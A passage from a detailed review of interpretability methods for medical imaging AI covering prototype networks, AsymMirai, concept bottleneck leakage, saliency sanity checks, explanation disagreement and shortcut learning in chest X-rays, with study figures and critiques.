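Rudin's group at Duke University adapted the method to mammograms. Radiologists recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being malignant, so a malignancy score alone does little to help them decide. They describe masses using a standard vocabulary, BI-RADS, which includes the type of margin. The group's model, IAIA-BL (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), first classifies the margin using prototypes and then uses the margin scores to predict malignancy.

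The developers first tried a plain ProtoPNet. It had high accuracy on held-out images, but its predictions were based on regions with no medical relevance to the margin. This is good evidence that the design is useful, because it let the developers see a fault they could not have seen from the accuracy figure alone.

To fix the fault, the researchers had a radiologist mark the relevant part of the margin on 30 of the dataset's 1,136 images, which came from 484 patients. During training, they penalised any prototype that matched outside the marked region or on an image of another class. They also replaced the single best match in step 3 with an average over the top few matches, which improved performance considerably.

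Barnett and colleagues found that their interpretable network classified margins no less accurately than a black-box network trained on the same data. That result doesn't show whether predicting malignancy from the margin scores reduces accuracy.

Other groups have extended the approach. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024) uses prototypes of several sizes, because some signs of a mass margin are very fine. The system in *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* combines three types of ultrasound image and gives radiologists an overall malignancy risk with six contribution scores.

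*An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* applied ProtoPNet to tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in slices, with less encouraging results. A radiologist who reviewed the explanations found that they did not match the signs radiologists learn to look for. She suggested that the network might be using a different range of grey values from the one radiologists use. If so, the explanations could accurately reflect how the network works and still be of little use to her.

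In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 medical imaging papers that made new contributions to prototype methods. Only 26 offered explanations based on image parts or whole example cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful. In many of the others, prototypes serve other purposes, such as training with few labelled images, and some models discard them before use.

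### AsymMirai

The largest test of an interpretable design against a leading black box concerns breast cancer risk. Mirai is a deep network that uses a screening mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer within one to five years. Its developers trained it on images from 56,786 patients, and it did well in tests at seven hospitals on three continents. Its first network turns each image into a feature map, and its second, a transformer, combines the maps into a risk estimate.

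Rudin's group found a clue to how Mirai works while applying it to datasets with images of only one breast. Mirai needs images of both, so the researchers mirrored the available image to replace the missing one, and Mirai rated every patient as low risk. They then mirrored images from complete examinations and again got low risk scores, even when a lesion was visible. A mirrored pair is perfectly symmetrical, so Mirai must rely heavily on differences between the left and right breasts.

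AsymMirai predicts breast cancer risk from differences between the left and right breasts. It passes the four standard mammogram views, two of each breast, through the image network from Mirai, an earlier risk model. It replaces Mirai's transformer with a comparison of the left and right feature maps at matching locations. For each of the two viewing angles, it finds the window with the largest difference, then averages the two differences to get the risk score. A doctor sees a heat map of the differences with a box around each of these windows. Unlike a post hoc saliency map, this heat map shows the values the model uses to calculate the score.

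The study covered 210,067 screening mammograms from 81,824 patients at Emory University's hospitals. The researchers compared the two models on a separate portion of this data, using 16,314 patients for the one-year predictions and 5,419 for the five-year predictions.

| Years ahead | AUC, AsymMirai | AUC, Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
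| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Mirai's lead is statistically significant in every row, even though the two models' confidence intervals overlap. Both models scored the same patients, so a paired test can detect a difference that comparing the intervals can miss. AsymMirai keeps about 85% of Mirai's advantage over random guessing (a score of 0.5) at one year and 76% at five. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because the researchers trained AsymMirai on other Emory patients, while Mirai's training images came from elsewhere. The one-year figures are the least relevant to prevention, since some cancers found within a year may already have been present when the images were taken.

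The heat map could help a radiologist see the cause of some errors and discount the score. In three false alarms that the researchers show, the window had landed on an asymmetry caused by a breast implant missing from one view, on a badly positioned breast, and on benign calcium deposits. Mirai also gave two of these three patients high scores, but with nothing to show why.

AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92 among 183 patients for whom the window stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next. But only five patients in the wider group with stable windows developed cancer, so the AUC depends on very few cases and is less impressive than it looks.

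AsymMirai is interpretable only in its last steps. Its front end is still a deep network, taken from Mirai, so a doctor learns where the breasts differ but not why the network treats the tissue as different. Reusing the front end also carried over Mirai's weaker performance for African American patients. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.63 for African American patients and 0.73 for white patients, and the gap was similar in Mirai, whose training data included few African American women.

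AsymMirai also does not explain Mirai. The correlation between their scores is about 0.7, so one accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other. When they disagree about a patient, the reason for Mirai's score remains unknown. A hospital that wants AsymMirai's explanation has to use its prediction as well, and accept that it ranks about five more pairs of patients in every hundred in the wrong order than Mirai does.

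### Concept bottleneck models

Doctors usually explain an image in terms of named findings rather than similar patches. A concept bottleneck model is built to do the same. One network, g, turns the image x into scores for a list of findings, and a second, f, predicts the label from those scores alone:

prediction = f(g(x))

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues used 36,369 data points from a collection of knee X-rays to develop a model that scores ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The model then predicts the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale from those scores. They needed training images for which radiologists had recorded both the findings and the severity.

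A radiologist can correct such a model. Suppose it reports a bone spur with a score of 0.9, and she recognises the bright spot as an artefact of the scan. She sets the score to 0, and f calculates the severity again. If f is a weighted sum, the prediction changes by

(true value − predicted value) × weight

so a weight of 0.5 would lower the severity by 0.45 of a grade. An ordinary network has no number for "bone spur" that she could change. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing some of the model's wrong findings with the recorded ones, and accuracy rose well above that of a standard network.

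They compared several ways of training the two parts, on the knees and on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour:

| Model | Knees, typical error in grades | Birds, share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained independently | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, f trained on the scores from g | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |

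The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee images, and the models needed far fewer training images than a standard network to reach the same accuracy. But the task suited this method because radiologists use the same findings to grade severity, so the list leaves out little of what determines the grade. By contrast, nobody has a complete list of the visible signs that predict who will develop cancer in five years.

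### Leakage

Adjusting both parts together did best on birds, but a bottleneck trained this way can leak. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines leakage as the concept layer passing on information about the target that the concept labels do not contain. Suppose two patients both have masses with irregular margins. If the model gives "irregular margin" a score of 0.95 for the one with cancer and 0.85 for the other, f can learn to tell them apart by that difference. A radiologist would read both scores as "irregular margin present" and would not know that the difference between them decided the diagnosis.

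Training both parts together encourages this, because any change to the concept scores that improves the diagnosis also lowers the training error. Some designs allow more of it. A concept embedding model, for example, represents each concept as a list of numbers and passes the lists to f, but the user sees only one score per concept.

One way to detect leakage is to retrain the model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the diagnosis, so if the model's accuracy is still well above chance, it must be using other information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* found strong leakage in a type of model that doesn't use human concept labels, and none in the model the paper proposes.

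Another way to measure leakage is to take the amount of information a model's score for a concept gives about the label and subtract the amount the concept's true value gives. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the difference averaged 0.05 for a standard bottleneck, 0.10 for a concept embedding model, and almost zero for a design that predicts the label from the image instead of from the concepts. A low leakage score can therefore mean that the concepts play no part in the prediction, which would make them useless as an explanation.

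### Where the accuracy comes from

The most detailed audit uses the same bird photographs, a collection called CUB. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues first tested how well the species could be identified from the concepts alone. They trained classifiers on the true concept labels for each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best classifier identified the species of 37.5% of the birds, while published accuracies for widely used concept models exceed 70%.

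Most models train on labels that are the same for every photograph of a species, and these match the labels for individual photographs only 82% of the time. When the researchers trained models on the individual labels instead, a standard bottleneck reached 58% accuracy and a concept embedding model 68%, still far above 37.5%. Some of the extra accuracy may be legitimate, because the individual labels are noisy (a single online worker labelled each photograph) and record a beak only as curved or not curved, while a network can detect how curved it is. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as a rough reference rather than an upper limit.

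They traced part of the extra accuracy to information that bypasses the displayed scores and sits in the longer lists that users do not see. With the individual labels, the concept embedding model was right 68% of the time, but a simple classifier given only its concept scores was right 52% of the time.

Concept scores can also carry information from the wrong part of the picture. In a common image network, each cell of the feature map can depend on most or all of the image, so a score for "curved beak" may reflect the whole bird. The researchers replaced this network with ones in which every score depends on a single small patch, and again fitted a simple classifier to the concept scores:

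| Area behind each concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With the 33-pixel patches, the concept scores carry about as much information as the true labels. Training the same model to also predict species raised the 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The drop from 72% to 43% may not be entirely due to field of view, because the networks may differ in other ways.

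Even with small patches, the model often based a concept's score on the wrong part of the photograph. When every photograph of a species had the same labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts mostly came from the head, which is the best clue to the species. The strongest match for a body concept was near the body only 18% of the time, compared with 46% when each photograph was labeled individually.

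In a final test, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, even though someone watching the concept scores would have seen almost no difference.

### What this means for medical models

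Medical versions avoid one of these problems if radiologists label the findings separately for each image, as they did for the knees. The shortcut through the head arose because all birds of a species shared the same labels. A hospital would recreate it if it assigned findings according to the diagnosis, for example by marking every melanoma as having an irregular border.

The wide field of view remains a concern because the knee model uses the same family of image networks as the bird models. Arthritis often produces bone spurs and a narrowed joint together, so a network could score "bone spur" partly from the narrowing. The score would be right for most patients but wrong for those with only one of the two. If a radiologist checked for a spur and corrected the score, they would be changing a number that f uses as a sign of general severity. Prototype heat maps have the same weakness, since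 the cell that matches a prototype may depend on distant parts of the mammogram.

There is less direct evidence from medical images. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) trained models on both the knee X-rays and the birds, but the examples that Saralajew and colleagues cite from it are saliency maps of birds. These maps show that the models used the whole bird to predict concepts such as wing pattern.

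### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model meant to recognise reptiles will fail if nobody included "scales", unless the missing information can reach the part that predicts the label some other way. He calls leakage benign if it supplies what the list lacks while the information about each named concept stays in the part of the model that a user can correct.

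To encourage this, he added to the training objective the error the model makes after someone has set every concept to its true value. He tested the method on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 unnamed numbers alongside the concepts identified 73% of the birds, while a model restricted to the concepts identified 48%. The first model predicted the concepts about as well as the second and improved more when he corrected them.

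He also compared the five largest weights that each model used for a species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two copies of the restricted model trained from different starting points (4.5). Without the extra training term, the two models shared only 2.0.

This shows that the named concepts had the largest individual weights, but 500 small weights can have a large combined effect. They probably account for most of the 25-point gain in accuracy, and a doctor could not inspect that part of the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model restricted to an incomplete list of concepts explains no more and is much less accurate. His point is fair when accuracy matters most, but weaker if the unnamed numbers encode a shortcut, such as the type of scanner. He accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern, though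 not one specific to concept models.

His claim that benign leakage leaves a model correctable also drew a reply. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that a correction can make predictions arbitrarily worse even when one of his two conditions holds exactly and the other holds as closely as one likes. This can happen because the corrected concept and the unchanged leaked information may form a combination for which f gives poor predictions.

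They are more concerned about doctors who correct only some of the findings, which is the likely use when a model has hundreds. An invented example shows the danger, even without leakage. A model adds 2 points for an irregular margin and 2 for a shadow behind the mass, and predicts cancer at 2 points or more. The patient has cancer, with a smooth margin and a shadow, but the model has both findings the wrong way round:

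| Findings used | Points | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular margin, no shadow (the model's errors) | 2 | Cancer |
| Smooth margin, no shadow (margin corrected) | 0 | No cancer |
| Smooth margin, shadow (both corrected) | 2 | Cancer |

Because the two errors had cancelled out, a radiologist who corrects only the margin turns a right answer into a wrong one. Verghese and colleagues found that Espinosa Zarlenga's training term does not reliably prevent this, because it covers only the case where every concept is correct. They added a penalty for any single correction that increases the error, and the two terms together substantially reduced the harm.

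### Corrections on breast ultrasound

In a November 2026 audit, *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues tested corrections on three collections of breast ultrasound images, one private and two public. Two specialists had independently recorded six kinds of BI-RADS findings for each image, without seeing the diagnosis, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

The researchers separate the effect of corrections into two parts:

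error after correction = error before correction + harm − gain

Harm is the average increase in error from corrections that make a prediction worse, and gain is the average decrease from those that improve it. A model can have low harm because it barely responds to corrections. For example, a model with a harm of 1 and a gain of 4 does less harm than one with a harm of 2 and a gain of 10, but it also benefits less from the radiologist's corrections.

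Lai and colleagues trained some ultrasound models to minimise the average error over all possible sets of corrections, and others to minimise the error for the worst set. They then gave both kinds the same corrections from the same starting predictions. In all 21 comparisons, worst-case training reduced the harm from corrections but reduced the gain by more, so the corrected predictions were worse overall.

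The loss could be much larger on images from another source. For models trained on the private collection, worst-case training increased the error by 0.009 on other images from that collection and by 0.140 on one of the public collections. Because the error is logarithmic, these increases are like multiplying the probability given to the right diagnosis by 0.99 and 0.87. A hospital that chose the model with the least harm would have picked the less helpful one on all three collections. The study tests corrections, not leakage, so it can't show how much of a diagnosis came from information outside the six findings.

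### Tying concepts to visible evidence

A doctor could check a concept score before relying on it if the score came with a reliable display of the evidence behind it. Barnett and colleagues had a radiologist mark the relevant regions, which works but takes expert time. Fang, Xu and colleagues try to avoid the need for these marks by using an image generator in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026).

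Their system converts an image into a code, which the generator can use to redraw the image, and predicts the concepts from that code. To find the evidence for a concept, software changes the code in steps to make the concept stronger or weaker, redraws the image at each step, and marks the areas that change consistently. For "irregular border" on a skin lesion, the marked area should follow the edge of the lesion. If it covers a ruler next to the lesion instead, the model has wrongly learned to treat the ruler as evidence of an irregular border.

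Fang and colleagues tested the system on 3,611 images of skin lesions with seven concepts and on a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays with 14. It predicted concepts about as well as earlier models did, but none of them did well on the X-rays. Its F1 score, which combines the share of reported findings that are right with the share of true findings the model reports, was 63% for skin and 39% for X-rays. The evidence that it locates concepts accurately consists of example images. Experts marked where each concept appears in the skin dataset, so Fang and colleagues could have measured how often the highlighted areas matched those marks.

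The labels in these tests also followed from the concepts by fixed rules. A lesion counted as melanoma if the model predicted at least two of the seven concepts, and an X-ray counted as abnormal if the model predicted at least one of the 14. Such rules leave little room for leakage in the final step, but they assume that the list of concepts is complete, which Espinosa Zarlenga considers unrealistic.

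In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build a small model to match a black box, using patterns that software has found inside an image network. They add patterns one at a time from a large pool, choosing each to explain cases where the two models still disagree, and stop when more patterns no longer help. This typically leaves a few dozen, few enough for software to propose names and for a person to check them. Their test data include skin lesions. They warn that even a well-named pattern can track a spurious cue, so someone with medical knowledge still has to review the patterns.

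## Tests of whether explanations match the model

The usual way to explain a medical image network is to train it without constraints and add a saliency map afterwards. According to *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), many large vendors of chest X-ray software display such maps. Nobody can tell by eye whether a map matches the model, so researchers change the network, the data or the explanation and measure the effect.

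### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this idea.

One test of saliency maps replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and draws a new map after each step. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so if its map still outlines the bird in a photo, this kind of map cannot explain how the trained network recognised it.

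The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation is the same as for a network trained on the real diagnoses, it explains nothing about the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

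They ran the tests on a standard network for photographs and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score for each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the last feature maps | Map changes |
| Integrated Gradients | Slopes averaged along a path from a baseline image, times the pixel's distance from the baseline | Signs change, but the outline remains |
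| Guided backpropagation | Slope, with negative values removed at each layer | Almost none |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation | Almost none |

Multiplying each slope by the pixel's value keeps the outline visible. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have a value of 0, so their products are also 0 and the digit stands out whatever the weights are. The eye therefore misses how much the map has changed. The correlation between the old and new maps drops to about zero almost as soon as the last layers are random, but only if the calculation includes plus and minus signs.

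Some maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explain this using a network with one layer of small filters. In that network, the slope at a pixel depends on which nearby neurons are active. The pattern of active neurons stays the same across a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even if the filters are random. On an X-ray, such a map would trace the ribs and the border of the heart, and a doctor could easily take this as a sign that the network had used them.

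Later studies complicate these results. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that maps from another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, still showed a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. A modified version removed much of the outline. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on how researchers randomise the weights. Grad-CAM passed, but by one measure of structural similarity, its maps for the photograph network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

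A method can also pass the tests without explaining the model, since one that drew meaningless blotches determined by the weights would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a new type of image network and took the large changes in its maps as a sign that they show what the model detects. The test supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

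### Heat maps compared with radiologists' drawings

Saporta and colleagues compared saliency maps with the areas radiologists marked. They used the same collection of chest X-rays as Fang and colleagues and kept 668 images from 500 other patients for testing. Two radiologists outlined every visible instance of ten conditions in the test images, and their outlines served as the correct answer. Three other radiologists then did the same task, to show how closely experts can be expected to agree.

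The researchers tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. They applied three methods to three network designs and the other four to one design. For each design, they combined 30 trained networks. Software turned each heat map into an outline by keeping the areas above a threshold.

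They used two measures. The stricter one is

overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one

If a radiologist marks 100 squares and the map marks 200, with 60 in common, the overlap is 60 out of the 240 squares marked by either, or 0.25. The hit rate is a more lenient measure that counts how often the hottest point of the map falls inside the correct outline. One map of fluid around the lungs had an overlap of only 0.078 but still counted as a hit.

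Grad-CAM generally did best. These are its results compared with the second group of radiologists:

| | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten conditions | 26.6% worse | 29.4% worse |
| Lung lesions (the largest gap) | 76.2% worse | 65.9% worse |
| Conditions on which it was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Conditions on which it was significantly better | 2 | 0 |

The two exceptions were collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces. On consolidation, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56% higher than the radiologists'. The radiologists often disagreed with each other about boundaries, and their average overlap was highest for an enlarged heart, at 0.72.

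These figures cover only X-rays on which the network correctly detected the condition. When the researchers also included X-rays the network got wrong, Grad-CAM's overlap was significantly worse for seven conditions instead of five.

The maps were least accurate for small, elongated or irregular findings, so they would be least useful to a doctor who needs help finding a small tumour. If a patient had several separate patches of disease, the map often covered them with one large blob. Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is part of the cause.

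Maps tended to be better when the network was more confident, and the researchers suggest that doctors might use them more safely in those cases. But the correlation between confidence and overlap was only 0.29 across all conditions, which is too weak for doctors to rely on confidence when deciding which maps to trust.

### A poor map or a poor model

A map that misses the disease may still be faithful, because the network may have based its prediction on something else. Saporta and colleagues' results for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, show how hard it is to tell whether a map is faithful. The network detected these devices with an AUC of 0.97, but the hottest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have used other signs that a patient was seriously ill, or the map's grid may have been too coarse to follow a thin tube.

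| What the network uses | Saliency method | Where the map is likely to point |
|---|---|---|
| The disease | Faithful | At the disease |
| A shortcut | Faithful | Elsewhere |
| The disease | Unfaithful | Often elsewhere |
| A shortcut | Unfaithful | Often elsewhere |

Saliency methods are meant to catch a network that relies on a shortcut. But when a saliency map highlights the wrong area, a hospital can't tell whether the network is relying on a shortcut or the map misrepresents a sound network. Saporta and colleagues call rejecting a sound network because of a bad map the "nightmare scenario".

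A map can mislead even when it highlights the right area. The heart is in much the same place on every frontal X-ray, so a method that always highlighted the lower middle of the chest would do fairly well on enlarged hearts without reflecting the network. The benchmark is strong evidence that doctors should not rely on these maps to locate disease, but weaker evidence about whether the maps are faithful to the networks, because nobody knew which parts of the X-rays the networks had used.

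### Different explanations of the same prediction

Explanation methods often disagree, as SHAP and LIME did about why the heart disease patient's risk was low. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. The researchers then applied six explanation methods to the same predictions. One of their models was a neural network that used seven facts about a defendant to predict whether COMPAS would rate the person as high risk.

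For ten of the 15 possible pairs of the six methods, the two rankings of the seven inputs were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other.

The pairs did somewhat better on feature agreement, the share of the top inputs that appear on both lists. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers compared the top five inputs out of only seven. Any two such lists share at least three inputs, and two lists chosen at random would share 71% of their inputs on average.

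The plain slope agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes for many noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed well with the slope multiplied by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, probably because the first pair measures the effect of a small change in an input and the second measures the input's contribution compared with a baseline, which can differ, as in the blood pressure example.

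Both explanations of a defendant's score can therefore be faithful to the model. A judge would need to know which quantity a chart shows, and a heading such as "importance" does not identify it.

The methods disagreed more on text. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches or single pixels. LIME's and SHAP's rankings of patches had a correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients' and SmoothGrad's rankings of pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

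*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model.

### A biased model with innocent explanations

The owner of a model may also want its explanations to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) consider a company that wants to sell a biased model and knows regulators will inspect it with one of these methods. Using ProPublica's COMPAS records, they started with a rule that rated every African American defendant as high risk and nobody else. They then built models that made the same decisions for nearly all real defendants but had harmless-looking explanations.

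| | Model built to fool LIME | Model built to fool SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the racist rule | 100% of defendants | 91% |
| Race no longer the top factor in the explanation | 100% | 84% |

In one defendant's LIME explanation, the weight on race went from −0.42 to zero, and an irrelevant input took its place.

The experiment shows what a dishonest owner could do, but it isn't evidence that explanations of ordinary models hide the use of race. Using both LIME and SHAP gives some protection, because the models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. An auditor could also have caught these models without an explanation method, by counting their decisions for real defendants by race. Subtler bias is harder to detect this way, because a difference between groups can also come from inputs such as prior arrests. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

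The danger is greatest with secret models, because outsiders can examine only the outputs that the owner lets them see.

### What revealed shortcuts in chest X-rays

Explanations would be especially useful if they exposed faults that accuracy figures hide. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied such a fault using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of those from the other two sources.

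A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from both hospitals combined, but only 0.82 on the Indiana images. Its AUC was also lower on images from each hospital alone, at 0.73 for NIH and 0.81 for Mount Sinai.

The likely reason is that the network could tell the hospitals apart. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUC of 0.86.

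To test this explanation, the researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of these cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
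| 1% | 9% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures in the last column are uncertain, but the difference between the extremes is large.

Heat maps played a limited part in this discovery. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

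Cues to an image's source were spread across the picture, perhaps because of differences in scanners or image compression. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them could each identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Someone who saw only those maps might have covered the token and wrongly considered the problem solved.

A network could also tell, with no errors, whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images. Their heat maps explained the network that identified hospitals, while the evidence about the network that detected pneumonia came from the Indiana test and the five artificial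 groups.

Saporta and colleagues cite a similar finding about COVID-19 by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They list it and the pneumonia study as cases in which a network may rely on irrelevant parts of an image, and they say heat maps can help people see this.

Some networks that rely on shortcuts would still pass a test at another hospital, which is a good reason to look at explanations as well. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a tube. A network that had learned to detect tubes could do well at every hospital that treats patients this way. But in an emergency department, it might miss patients with a newly collapsed lung and no tube yet. A heat map centred on the tube could raise the suspicion that the network relies on tubes, and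 a test on X-rays taken before treatment could confirm it.

### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

Post hoc explanations do better in a recent study of structured data. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, they do this as follows:

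1. Calculate SHAP values for people in the training data.
2. For each input, such as blood pressure, divide those people into about 20 groups by their reading and average the SHAP values in each group. This gives a curve.
3. For a new person, read off each curve at that person's value and add up the results, together with a constant that sets the average level.
4. Compare the total with the model's actual prediction.

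The study scored the match with R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the rebuilt predictions reproduce. A perfect match scores 1, and always guessing the model's average prediction scores 0. The study covered 13 real datasets, including records of heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer, and four kinds of black-box model, one of which was a neural network.

SHAP's average R² was 0.80 and LIME's was 0.54. Shuffling the values along each SHAP curve lowered SHAP's score to −0.42, so the score depends on what the explanation contains. Rescaling LIME's curves to fit the model raised LIME's score to 0.76. The curves had roughly the right shape but understated the effects.

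They also compared the rebuilt predictions with the true outcomes:

| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.917 |
| Additive curves fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear formula | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results count somewhat against Rudin's view. The interpretable additive model was less accurate than the black boxes, and the SHAP curves contained almost as much information about the outcome as the additive model. A hospital could therefore keep the more accurate model and still learn most of what the additive one would show. They add that the results don't settle the debate, which also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions.

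The AUCs make the explanations look more faithful than they are. An R² of 0.80 means that the SHAP curves miss a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions, and two predictors with similar AUCs can disagree about many individual patients. An additive model's curves miss nothing, because they are the model. Part of the accuracy gap may come from using an additive model without terms for pairs of inputs. In the pneumonia and readmission studies, additive models with selected pairs did about as well as the black boxes. But the gap could also be larger in practice, because 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box, and a developer would choose the best one for each dataset.

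The averages can also hide rare failures. Selbæk and Hammer left out one dataset because a single model trained on it distorted every average. They had rebuilt that model's predictions from partial dependence curves, which show the average prediction when one input is set to each of its possible values. The rebuilt predictions matched the model's far worse than always guessing its average prediction would have. None of the 13 datasets contained court records or images, so the study provides little evidence about recidivism scores or X-ray networks.

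### Measures that prefer worse explanations

Hospitals and software companies may choose an explanation method by its score on a published measure of quality. Selbæk and Hammer tested five such measures, along with their own, by damaging explanations. They added increasing amounts of noise to the curves or shuffled the values, then recorded how often each measure gave the intact explanation a higher score than the damaged one, which would happen half the time by chance.

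| Measure | Right on average | Right when the values were shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98% | 100% |
| Rebuilding predictions | 97% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 74% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 35% | 29% |
| Complexity | 32% | 28% |

The infidelity metric tests whether the attributions account for how the model responds to small changes in its inputs. It performed well under heavy noise but usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score. Selbæk and Hammer say this happens because the metric depends on the size of the attributions, which shuffling does not change.

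Sparseness and complexity metrics measure how much an explanation concentrates on a few inputs. Noise tends to inflate the importance assigned to some inputs at random, which makes a damaged explanation look more concentrated and improves its score. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, but benchmarks often report them alongside metrics that are, so a buyer could easily mistake a better score for a better explanation.

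The test is itself biased because it damages curves, and three of the six measures use attributions derived from those curves. A measure that scores well on the test may still be unsafe to use alone. Max-sensitivity, for example, measures how much an explanation changes when the inputs change slightly, so a tool that gave every patient the same explanation would get a perfect score.

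## The inner workings and stated reasoning of language models

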